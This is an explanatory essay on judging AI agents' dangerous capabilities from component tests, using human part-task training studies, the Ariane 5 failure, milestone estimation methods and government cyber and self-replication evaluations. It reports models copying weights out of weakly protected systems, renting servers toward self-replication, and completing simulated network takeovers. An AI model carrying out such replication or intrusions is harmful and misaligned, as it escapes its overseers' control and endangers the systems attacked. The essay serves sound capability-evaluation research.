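# Where human part-task evidence misleads about the capabilities of AI agents

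## What studies of people and engineered systems say about parts and wholes

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would let it, or a person using it, cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations to help decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. Many of the models tested work as AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, a command line and a file for notes. The scaffold runs each command the model writes, returns the result, and repeats this until the model stops or uses up its budget.

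Evaluators can rarely let an agent attempt a complete project, or whole task, in the real world. No one would let an agent try to shut down a working hospital, and even a harmless simulation of a full project may need weeks of running time and specialists to judge the result. Evaluators therefore divide the project into steps and test each one separately as a component task. To break into a company's network, for example, an agent has to find a weak server, write code that exploits the weakness, steal a password, use it to reach a second machine and copy out files, all without setting off an alarm. An evaluator can build a small exercise for each step and record whether the agent passes or fails. Someone then has to judge from those results whether the agent could carry out the intrusion from start to finish.

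Two older bodies of work are relevant to that judgement. For more than a century, psychologists have compared practising parts of a task with practising the whole task, and engineers have long seen assemblies fail even though every part passed its test.

### Three ways of cutting up a task

Transfer is psychologists' term for the effect of earlier practice on later performance. *Transfer*, a review chapter on training from the US National Academies, calls the effect positive when the earlier practice helps with the new task and negative when it gets in the way. Transfer is part-to-whole when the earlier task is a component of the later one. Part-task training, in which people practise the parts of a skill separately before the whole, relies on this kind of transfer.

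Goettl and Shute (1996), in *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique*, trace the theory behind part-task training to three assumptions: complex skills consist of basic component skills plus strategies for organising them, people can process only so much at once, and fluency in the components matters for skill in the whole. A learner who drills the parts can therefore build fluency without having to handle everything together. An evaluator who treats component scores as evidence about a whole task also assumes that skill is made up of parts, but the limit on processing is a claim about human minds.

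How well part-task training works depends on how the trainer divides or simplifies the task. *Part-Task Training Strategies in Simulated Carrier Landing Final Approach Training* (Wightman, 1983) describes three methods that Wightman and Gavan Lintern had distinguished. Later researchers mostly cite them from the pair's 1985 review. Segmentation divides a task along time or space. A trainee pilot might practise only the last 2,000 feet of a carrier landing, then the last 4,000, then the last 6,000. Fractionation separates things the trainee does at the same time, such as controlling an aircraft's pitch and roll. Simplification keeps all the parts but makes the task easier, with slower controls or fewer targets.

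The scheme fits the network intrusion fairly well. Segmentation would give each stage its own exercise. Fractionation would make hiding one's traces a separate exercise from the break-in that leaves them. Simplification would keep the full intrusion but switch off the network's alarms.

In Wightman's own experiment, learners practised carrier landings in a flight simulator. Those who practised the approach in segments did better on a later test of the full approach than those who flew the full approach throughout training. The gain mattered most for learners with poor motor skills, who did worst of all after whole-task training and did not recover from its bad effects, whereas more skilled learners quickly did. Wightman also tried simplifying the task by starting with a small control lag and increasing it. This made no overall difference, but it hurt the less skilled learners.

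A landing suits segmentation because the pilot's margin for error narrows towards touchdown, so a learner who starts near the deck gets extra practice where the margin is smallest. Other tasks don't divide so well. In *Effects of task complexity and task organization on the relative efficiency*, Naylor and Briggs (1963) proposed that a task's suitability for part-task training depends on its complexity and its organization, meaning how far its parts depend on one another. For a highly organized task, they expected whole-task training to be better at every level of complexity. For a task whose dimensions are independent, they expected part-task training to overtake it as complexity rises. Eight groups of learners practised predicting events in a sequence governed by probabilities. The groups covered every combination of high or low complexity, dependent or independent dimensions, and whole-task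 or progressive-part practice, in which the learner adds one part after another. The results fitted the hypothesis.

Naylor and Briggs's rule became the standard rule of thumb, but later evidence has weakened it. *A Review of the Literature on Part-Task and Whole-Task Training* (Teague, Gittelman and Park, 1994) reports that few studies had tested the rule directly and that some of those contradicted it. In several experiments, part-task training worked better even on difficult tasks with tightly connected parts. The review cites the psychologist Robert Stammers (1980), who attributed the inconsistent results to the lack of an agreed way to describe how complex or organized a task was. This makes the rule hard to use for prediction, because a wrong forecast can always be blamed on a misjudgement of the task's organization. Asking how much a task's parts depend on one another, as Naylor and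 Briggs did, has held up better than the rule they proposed.

### What the pooled experiments found

A 2013 meta-analysis by Wickens, Hutchins, Carolan and Cumming covered 37 transfer studies of part-task training and increasing difficulty, a strategy in which people practise an easy version of the task that then gets harder. The 22 qualifying studies of part-task training yielded 65 comparisons between people who had practised parts and people who had practised the whole. These figures come from *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014), which summarises the US Army research programme that included the meta-analysis.

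The researchers used two measures of effect. The transfer ratio divides the later performance of the part-trained group by that of the whole-trained group, so a value below 1 means the part-trained group did worse. Hedges' g is the part-trained group's average minus the whole-trained group's, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group, so 0 means no difference. If the whole-trained learners average 80 points, the part-trained learners average 73, and the standard deviation within each group is 20, the ratio is 0.91 and g is −0.35.

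| Comparison | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| All part-task training | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Parts that run concurrently in the whole task | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Parts that follow one another in the whole task | no cost or benefit | no cost or benefit |
| More difficult tasks | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| Less difficult tasks | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Experienced trainees | 0.84 | −0.93 |
| Novices | 0.84 | −0.25 |
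| Variable-priority training | 1.27 | +0.74 |

The evidence for the overall loss of 13% in the top row is weaker than it looks. Only the ratio reached statistical significance. The studies supplied enough data to calculate g for just 35 of the 65 comparisons, so the two columns draw on different sets of comparisons. The researchers also treated several comparisons from one study as independent, which makes any pooled estimate look more certain than it is.

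The effect of practising parts separately depended on their timing in the whole task. When the parts ran concurrently, people who had practised them separately did markedly worse than those who had practised the whole task. The effect size, a g of −0.35, puts the average part-trained learner at roughly the 36th percentile of the whole-trained group, if scores follow a bell curve. When the parts came one after another, separate practice neither helped nor hurt on average. Wightman and Lintern's 1985 review of motor tasks had suggested the same pattern, and *Training principles to advance expertise* (Healy, Kole and Bourne, 2014) advises trainers to use part-task training for sequential parts and avoid it for simultaneous ones.

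Plott and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of part-task training to timesharing, the skill of dividing attention between activities, which nobody can practise on one activity at a time. The result for variable-priority training, in the bottom row of the table, fits that explanation. In this method, learners always perform the whole task, but the trainer asks them to emphasise different aspects in turn. They can therefore concentrate on one part while still practising how to combine the parts. These learners beat the comparison groups by 27%.

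The null result for sequential parts means that people trained on the parts and people trained on the whole task ended up about equally good at the whole task. The comparison doesn't show how good that was, since both groups could have been excellent or both poor. The result therefore doesn't show that a person who can do each step can do the sequence.

### Which parts matter, and when to use them

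Goettl and Shute studied an earlier problem, that the person who lists a task's parts may get the list wrong. They had watched people fly a desktop flight simulator and derived a set of component tasks, from simple pitching and rolling up to finding a gate on a map and flying through it. In their first experiment, people who trained on these components improved at the full task but did not catch up with people who had trained on it directly.

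The researchers then ran the comparison in reverse, which they call backward transfer. They tested the people who had only ever flown the full task on its components. If these people did well on a component they had never practised separately, the full task had presumably exercised it. Only some components passed this check. In a second experiment, Goettl and Shute trained a new group on the critical components alone, and this group did as well as people who had trained on the whole task. The finding gives evaluators reason to be cautious about failures as well as passes, since an agent that fails a component test may have failed at something the whole task does not need.

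Most of this research tests whether practising parts helps. An evaluator wants to know whether skill at the parts predicts success at the whole, and an older experiment that Goettl and Shute recount comes closer to that question. Salthouse and Prill (1983) had people judge where moving objects' paths would cross, divided them into strong and weak performers, and then measured them on the component operations. The two groups scored about the same on the components, so those scores would have been almost no help in identifying who was good at the task. The difference was that strong performers ran through the sequence of operations repeatedly, while weak performers ran through it once.

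Separate exercises can also leave out a skill that the whole task requires. According to the National Academies' chapter, Charney and Reder (1987), who studied how people learn computer systems, argued that if an exercise always makes it obvious which procedure to use, the learner never has to recognise the situation that calls for it. The same chapter reports that people who learned to work out what functions in the programming language LISP would do got better at working out others but not at writing them, and that practice in writing functions did not help people read them. An agent given a component exercise labelled "exploit this server" does not have to notice that the server is worth attacking, as it would in the whole task.

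### A simulator and a live robot

The Army programme also ran its own experiments, and one shows that findings are less clear-cut in a practical setting. McDermott, Carolan and colleagues (2013), in *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment*, trained 39 volunteers to drive a small robot vehicle by remote control through a model city while they spotted other vehicles and classed each as friendly, enemy or neutral. Driving and spotting happen at the same time but compete only for the operator's attention, since neither physically affects the other. Earlier studies had mostly concerned parts that interlock, like clutch and gear lever.

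All the volunteers trained in a simulator first and used the real robot a week later. One group practised only the parts of the task in the simulator, a second only the whole task, and a third the parts followed by the whole. A fourth group practised the parts in the simulator, then practised them again on the day of the test with the live equipment or with video and pictures taken from it. To pass, a volunteer had to complete a run on the real robot within the time limit, find and correctly classify every vehicle, and avoid collisions and wrong turns. Twenty-nine of the 39 volunteers passed within the session, with no significant difference between the groups.

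The group with the extra practice did best. Its successful members needed an average of 2.43 runs to reach the standard, compared with more than five for those who had practised parts and then the whole in the simulator. They averaged 7.77 minutes on the live robot, compared with 14.27 for successful members of the other groups. McDermott and colleagues take this as support for part-task training in the live setting, since it cut time on the expensive machine by almost half. But no other group had any training that day, so the study cannot show whether the benefit came from practising parts or from practising at all. The researchers call for a comparison group that trains on the whole task with the live robot.

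The cleaner comparison is between people who had practised only parts of the task in the simulator and people who had practised only the whole. On their first run with the robot, the part-trained volunteers averaged 9.1 collisions and the whole-trained 4.56. Among those who eventually passed, the part-trained needed 4.13 runs on average and the whole-trained 3.43. Both differences are in the direction expected from the meta-analysis. Neither was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with nine or ten people in each group and enormous variation between individuals.

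### Components that pass and systems that fail

Engineers check whether a part, such as a pump or a piece of software, does what its specification requires, rather than training it. In software, a unit test exercises one component by itself, an integration test exercises several components together, and a system test runs the complete product under conditions as close to real use as the testers can manage. Software teams do all three because components that pass their unit tests often fail when they are joined.

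A component can pass its tests alone and still fail when connected to the rest of the system. To test it alone, the tester writes a stand-in for whatever would normally supply its inputs. The stand-in reflects the tester's beliefs about the real source: which units it uses, how large its numbers get, in what order its messages arrive, and what it sends when something has gone wrong. If one of those beliefs is false, the component and its test can share the mistake, so the test passes and the fault appears only when the real source replaces the stand-in. Ten components also make 45 possible pairs, and different teams may own the two sides of a pair, each with reason to think that the other has dealt with a problem.

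The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is the best-documented case. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the rocket lost all guidance information, swerved and broke up. In a report that July, an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The engineers had reused its software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

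One routine in that software aligned the instruments before launch. Keeping it running for a while after lift-off served a purpose on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5, where the engineers left it in anyway. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained horizontal speed fast enough to reach that limit, and the programmers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected to save processor time. Ariane 5 flew a different early path and gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption that a random hardware fault had caused it and the backup unit would take over. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a moment earlier.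 The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had never happened.

The board noted that the unit's supplier had only followed its specification, which called for stopping the processor. The specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so the supplier did not test the unit on it. In ground simulations of the whole rocket, engineers had replaced the inertial units with software that imitated their output, partly because the units had already passed qualification. Investigators later ran the actual software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the in-flight failure.

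NASA's loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 is a more famous mismatch but a weaker example, because one component violated its specification. The ground software delivered thruster data in pound-force seconds instead of the newton-seconds that the interface specification required. A proper test against that specification would have caught the error, whereas no amount of testing the Ariane unit against its own requirements would have caught the Ariane error.

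Cases like these show that a system can fail completely even when every component passed its tests. They do not show how often this happens, because inquiry boards meet after disasters and do not examine systems that worked with parts slightly out of tolerance. A failed component test can also be weak evidence about the whole system, because good engineering includes backups that do not share the fault, so some component failures do not matter.

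### What each body of work measured

The experiments on people measured learning. Their subjects started without the skill, practised for minutes or hours, and then took a test on the whole task, so the results compare part practice with whole practice. A transfer ratio of 0.71 means that part-trained people performed 71% as well as whole-trained people. It does not mean that someone who passes every component has a 71% chance of passing the whole, and that chance can't be calculated from the experiments' figures. An agent has usually finished training before it is evaluated, so the evaluation samples what it can already do. Its training may also have included many whole tasks as well as parts.

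The engineering record concerns faults in fixed designs. Ariane's inertial unit ran the same instructions whatever the rocket was doing, and it could not check whether shutting down made sense in flight or try another calculation. An agent that gets an absurd result from one step can sometimes notice and redo the step. It can also fail to notice, or misread the result and carry on, and we can't learn from the training experiments or the accident reports how often each will happen.

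## The inference from component tests to a whole task

Evaluators use component tests to conclude that an agent that passes every part can do the whole task, or that an agent that fails a part cannot. Neither conclusion follows from the other, and they go wrong for different reasons. An agent might pass every exercise for a network intrusion but fail the intrusion because it never works out which server to attack. Another might fail the password-stealing exercise but complete the intrusion because it finds a machine that needs no password.

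The two mistakes also have different consequences. An evaluator who relies too heavily on a full set of passes will overestimate the agent, and a company may restrict a harmless model as a result. Relying too heavily on a failed part will lead the evaluator to underestimate the agent, and the company may release a dangerous model. Developers who argue that a model is safe because it lacks some ability often rely on a failed part.

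### Five premises

Both conclusions rely on premises that hold fairly well for a trainee in a simulator or a rocket on a launch pad, but each of these premises could fail for an AI agent.

| Premise | In the human and engineering cases | How an agent could differ |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt: the performer gets one try at each part | A rocket has one launch | An operator can run the same step again at little cost |
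| One performer: a single performer with fixed limits does everything | A trainee has one pair of hands and one stock of attention | An operator can run several copies, or give the model more text to work with |
| Own integration: the performer chooses, orders and joins the parts | The trainee flies the full approach unaided | A user, a program or another agent can join the parts |
| Equal difficulty: a part is as hard alone as inside the whole | Engineers expect a unit to behave in flight as it did on the test bench | Earlier steps can leave useful information behind, or a mess |
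| Same route: the performer does the whole by the steps the tester listed | A carrier landing has one approach path | An agent can skip a step or reach the goal another way |

The inference that an agent will fail a whole task because it failed one part depends on all five premises. The agent may still complete the task if it can retry the step, hand it to someone else or avoid it, or if the step is easier in context. Retries and outside help do not weaken the inference from passing every part to completing the task, because they can only add to what the agent achieves. But that inference assumes that the parts are no harder in context than alone, and that someone joins them together. The component tests do not measure the joining.

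Some of these premises were doubtful before anyone tested an AI agent. Goettl and Shute found components that appeared unnecessary, which cast doubt on the same-route premise, and the loss of Ariane 5 cast doubt on the equal-difficulty premise.

### Which differences weaken the comparison

An AI agent differs from a trainee pilot in many ways, most of which do not matter here. An argument from analogy starts with a familiar case, the source, and infers that a less familiar case, the target, shares some further feature with it. Many similarities and differences between the two have no bearing on that feature, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) rejects, as a general rule, the common textbook advice that every similarity strengthens the argument and every difference weakens it. It cites an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which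 "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logical rules give no reason to think that congruent line segments do.

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test, and two of its conditions matter here. First, causal relations in the source must connect the known similarities to the feature we want to infer. Second, we must not already know that the target lacks the source's essential properties or causal relations. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. On Hesse's view, that analogy failed the second condition once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

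Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks Hesse was broadly right but required too much. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by points, yet his argument was reasonable. Bartha also objects that a difference can be essential to one inference and irrelevant to another. In his own account, published in 2010, the person making the argument must first state how the known similarities and the inferred feature are connected in the source. Any feature that this connection relies on is critical. The argument fails if the target is known to lack a critical feature, but other differences do not defeat it.

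For component tests, this means asking what produced each finding about people or machines. The mismatch behind the Ariane failure can also occur when an agent writes a script for one file format and then receives files in another.

The findings on concurrent tasks are more vulnerable to differences between people and agents, because Plott and colleagues explain them by the way people divide their attention. If an agent does not divide its attention as people do, the findings support neither the prediction that it will perform as people do nor the opposite prediction. The evaluator then has no human evidence on the point and must test the agent.

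### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a whole task has ten required steps and an agent has a 0.9 chance of completing each one. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. So an agent that scores 90% on every component would fail the whole task in roughly two runs out of three.

Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Imagine a hundred runs in which each step fails ten times. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the failures use up all hundred runs and the agent never finishes. If all ten steps fail in the same ten runs, the agent finishes the other ninety. For *n* required steps with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of completing the whole lies between these limits:

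max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ chance of the whole ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

Few real tasks will come near the lower limit, since that would require that no two steps ever fail in the same attempt. Steps often fail together because of a shared cause, such as the agent misreading its instructions, and this raises the chance of completing the whole task above 0.35. The chance can also fall below 0.35, for example when an agent uses up most of its token budget (the text it may read and write) on a hard early step and has less left for the later ones.

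The upper limit supports the conclusion from a failed part, since a task cannot be likelier to succeed than its least likely required step. But both limits assume that each figure is the agent's chance of completing that step during the whole task (the equal-difficulty premise) and that the agent has to complete the step (the same-route premise). Suppose an agent scores 5% on one component and is certain to complete all the others. The upper limit for the whole task is then 5%. But if the agent finds a way round the hard step in half its runs, it completes the whole task in 52.5% of all runs.

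Evaluators can multiply the chances of success at each step even when the steps are not independent. The chance of completing a sequence is the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second in runs that completed the first, and so on. The product is correct if evaluators can measure each chance under the conditions that the agent's earlier successes create.

### Estimating a whole task from its milestones

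Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They first ran the agent on the whole task. If it never succeeded, they tested it on milestones, which are points the agent has to pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, they used a human-written solution to set up the computer as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones. They ran the agent from there several times and counted how often it passed. Multiplying the pass rates gives an estimate of the agent's success rate on the whole task.

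A single milestone with no passes would make that product zero, an estimate that a handful of runs can't justify. Phuong and colleagues therefore started by treating every possible pass rate as equally likely, then updated on the results of the runs. After ten failures in ten runs, for instance, the expected pass rate is 1 in 12. They combined the updated distributions for all the milestones and reported an upper bound that had a 97.5% probability of exceeding the whole-task success rate.

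One of their tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, which gave an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on their chance of completing the whole task. The method is attractive because it reached this bound with forty short runs per model, while establishing it directly would take about 10,000 complete runs without a success. That reduction depends on assuming that a complete run would follow the same route and that the prepared starting points resemble the ones the agent would reach by itself.

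Højmark and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the milestone method reduces random variation in estimates but introduces bias, a systematic error that more runs will not remove. They built ten small computer tasks with sequential steps and ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo a hundred times on each. At first they counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Under that rule, the milestone estimates generally matched the observed success rates.

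Then they counted only the final answer, which is usually all that matters in practice. For seven of the ten tasks, the observed success rate now fell outside the method's 97.5% interval, and the estimates were generally too low. In a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the agent reached the right answer in 79% of runs. Under the new rule, an agent could also succeed by guessing its way past a step, using an approach that the evaluators had not foreseen, or solving a step without submitting it. The error could be larger on open-ended tasks, which have many more possible routes.

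The same experiments showed a problem with the prepared starting points. On one two-step task, the agent passed the first milestone in only seven of a hundred runs, and those seven solutions were poor. Starting the second milestone from them gave an estimated success rate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The agent's actual success rate was 1%. The difficulty of the second step depended on who had done the first, so the equal-difficulty premise led to an estimate that was too low in one case and too high in the other.

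Multiplying the pass rates of component tests can also give the wrong answer when success on the components has a shared cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple case. In one run out of ten, an agent finds a sound plan and passes both milestones of a task; in the other nine, it passes neither. When the agent starts fresh at each milestone, it has no plan from earlier work, so it passes each test 10% of the time, and multiplying gives 1%. But an agent that reaches the second milestone by its own work must already have the sound plan, so its true chance of finishing the task is 10%.

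Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also ask what the forty failures on "Implement paper" would support if the agent could keep trying. They set a target of at most a 1% chance of completing the task, at 97.5% confidence, and count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record meets the target for up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record meets the target for only 10, because the agent then needs just one success at each milestone. Both figures assume that no other route exists and that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, and the milestone runs do not check either assumption.

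### Counting an expert's help

When the agent never passed some milestone, Phuong and colleagues used a further fallback they call expert best-of-N. At each step, they sampled N possible actions from the model, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by the probability the model assigned them. A human expert then chose the first one that seemed to make progress. An agent is presumably further from managing alone if the expert often has to choose actions far down the list.

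They measured the expert's help in bits, a unit of information. Choosing the action at rank *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, so the top action counts as 1 bit and the third as about 3.6. The estimated chance of success without the expert is the product of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) over all the choices. If the expert picks ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 over five actions, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 576.

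The expert best-of-N estimate of a model's chance of succeeding unaided halves even when the expert picks the model's top choice. Ten trivial actions that the model would have taken unaided therefore reduce the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. Højmark's team included a task in which the agent only had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of unaided runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. The score can still serve as a rough measure of how much help a model needs, but not as the chance that it succeeds without help.

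### Components of self-replication

RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), took a less mathematical approach. It tests the components of autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up running copies of itself on other computers. It divides replication into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models.

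The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that number fell to 9. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some service providers require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

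The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if the models improved in their weak areas or people helped them. They based this conclusion on the components the models failed, and they were right to include the qualification about human help. An agent may fail an identity check every time, but an accomplice with a valid passport can pass it on the agent's behalf. The researchers could see this without estimating a probability for the whole task, and multiplying their component scores would have hidden it.

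### Part scores and whole scores in practice

In 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on both isolated exercises and a long simulated attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. The simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the other seven runs must have averaged about 18.

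The 73% and 30% scores describe different material, because AISI did not take the challenges from the simulated attack, and the model also had a larger token budget for the attack. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't directly measure how much harder the whole is than its parts. If the attack's 32 steps were independent and the model had a 73% chance of completing each one, it would have about 1 chance in 24,000 of finishing. Under the same assumption of independence, a 30% success rate corresponds to more than 96% per step. Most steps in the attack must have been much easier for the model than an expert challenge, or the steps must have tended to succeed or fail together, or both. An evaluator who had multiplied the challenge scores would have dismissed an attack that the model could carry out. The 30% figure also comes from only ten runs, so the true success rate could plausibly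 be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of the same model. The model solved all six of the longest isolated tasks every time, though each would take experts eight hours or more. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time and finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs. Again, the isolated tasks are not matched parts of the attacks, but the newer model solved all of them every time and still failed "Cooling Tower" in most runs.

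"Cooling Tower" also shows how a component test can measure a skill that an end-to-end test may not reach. It involves operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A separate exercise starting at the industrial equipment could have tested that skill directly. The simulated attacks were also incomplete versions of a real one, because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

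Part scores and whole scores are easier to compare when they come from the same runs. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks on Macs, including 140 that involve several applications. Each of these has between two and seven checkpoints, 4.1 on average, and an agent passes the task only if it meets them all. For example, a task to create a calendar and add three events has one checkpoint for the calendar and one for each event. Using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, GPT-5.4 passed 48.6% of the tasks, with a checkpoint score of 64.1%.

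A checkpoint score can never be lower than the share of tasks passed, because every passed task earns full marks and a failed one can still earn some. The gap between the two measures therefore reflects only the partial progress of the failed runs, which passed about 30% of their checkpoints. Some of that credit is easy to get. Certain checkpoints only test that the agent has not damaged existing files, so two models that could not operate their scaffold at all still scored 4.9%.

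Multiplying the average part scores, as if the four checkpoints were independent and each had a 64.1% pass rate, would give a whole-task success rate of about 17%. GPT-5.4 achieved almost three times that, because its successes tended to fall in the same tasks, as did its failures. One possible reason is that some checkpoints depend on others. In the calendar task, for example, an agent that never creates the calendar has nowhere to put the events. Some tasks may also be easier than others throughout, which would produce clusters in the combined figures even if the checkpoints within each task were independent.

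Other research finds that a whole task can be much harder than its parts suggest. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail and concluded that agents competent at sub-skills do not reliably succeed at the full task. They connect this with the "compositionality gap", the difference between a model's success on sub-tasks in isolation and on the task that combines them. One of their examples is TravelPlanner, a 2024 test in which a model plans a trip of several days within a budget and other constraints. GPT-4 produced a plan that met every constraint only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual constraints far more often.

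That figure comes from a model that is now several generations old, and satisfying many constraints at once is different from completing many steps in order. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models later reached about 10% on the same test, and that the best combination of a reasoning model and separate plan-checking software reached about 65%. Much of the missing ability was in checking the parts against one another, which a program outside the model could do.

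## Doing several things at once

People who have practised the parts of a task separately probably do badly when they have to do them at the same time because they have not learned to divide their attention. An AI agent mostly avoids this problem when the environment waits for each of its actions. Agents can still do worse on a whole task than on its parts, but for other reasons and on other kinds of task.

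### Two simple tasks at the same moment

*A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* (Schubert, Kübler and Strobach, 2024) reviews experiments that pair two easy tasks. In one task, a circle appears on the left, in the centre or on the right of a screen, and the person responds with the matching finger. In the other, the person hears a low, medium or high tone and says "one", "two" or "three". People respond more slowly when the circle and the tone come together than when either comes alone. Psychologists call this difference the dual-task cost.

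A common explanation is that people have a bottleneck in choosing responses. They can see the circle while they hear the tone, and can move a finger while they speak, but the second choice has to wait for the first. Schubert and colleagues think unpractised people lose further time because they have to call up the rules of the second task after finishing the first. With suitable practice, they learn to hold both sets of rules ready from the start.

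An experiment by Strobach and colleagues, which the review describes, tested which kind of practice teaches this. Three groups practised for five sessions, with 465 trials of each task per session. One practised the tasks in separate blocks, and another performed them simultaneously. The third did one task at a time in random order, so its members had to be ready for either. In the final test, the simultaneous group's dual-task cost on the tone task was 21% of the separate-practice group's. The random-order group's was 29%, although its members had never practised the two tasks together.

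All three groups were equally good at each task alone, so testing the tasks separately could not have distinguished them. But when they combined the tasks, performance dropped almost five times as much in one group as in another. This is the clearest evidence that time-sharing is a separate skill and that people don't acquire it by practising each task alone.

The skill of doing two tasks at once partly carries over to new material. When researchers replaced the visual task with an unfamiliar one, doing both tasks at once made performance drop 69% as much for people who had practised the original tasks together as for people who had practised them separately. With an unfamiliar tone task, the figure was 35%. When both tasks were new, the only advantage was fewer errors, though the figure was 36% for a later group that had practised many changing pairs of tasks over 16 sessions.

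The advantage of practising tasks together disappeared in experiments where the tasks were more difficult. Schubert and colleagues suggest that two demanding sets of rules may not fit into working memory at once, however much a person practises. Ten of the 13 studies in their review come from their own group, and naming tones is very different from flying an aircraft.

People who practice two tasks together can also come to depend on doing them together. Healy and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to estimate time while counting through the alphabet. When they no longer had to count, their estimates could get worse. A tester who examined only their time estimates would have underrated what they could do in the full task.

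### Space Fortress

In the 1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a project comparing ways of teaching people Space Fortress, a video game designed to be demanding. The player steers a ship without brakes or friction and tries to destroy a fortress in the middle of the screen. *Parietal plasticity after training with a complex video game* lists the tasks the player has to do at once. The player must keep the ship within a set area and range of speeds. Destroying the fortress takes ten missiles fired 250 milliseconds apart, followed by a quicker double shot. The player also has to remember three letters to know which mines are hostile, and watch a stream of symbols for two dollar signs in a row, which signal a bonus.

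To provide a baseline, Foss and colleagues (1989) had 40 people play for ten one-hour sessions with only the standard instructions, as reported in *Unsupervised Practice*. The players' scores rose steadily, but they learned at different rates and settled on different strategies.

Practising parts of the game separately worked well, even though much happens at once in the full game. In *Adaptive and Part-Whole Training in the Acquisition of a Complex Perceptual-Motor Skill*, Mané, Adams and Donchin (1989) had one group practise essential subtasks before playing the full game. Two other groups played the full game under adaptive training, in which the time pressure rose or fell with the player's performance. The group that practised the subtasks did better than all the others. One adaptive group beat the control group and the other only equalled it, perhaps because habits from the slow version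 of the game hurt players in the fast one.

*The Training of Complex Task Performance* (Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues, 1989) compared three ways of training 33 people to play the game. One group spent part of its training time on a series of subtasks. Another always played the whole game, while instructions and feedback drew attention to different components of it. The control group simply played. The subtask group scored highest and the control group lowest. But when everyone had to do other tasks while playing, the group trained on the whole game with shifting emphasis held up best. A player's score on the game by itself was therefore a poor guide to how well the skill would hold up under extra demands.

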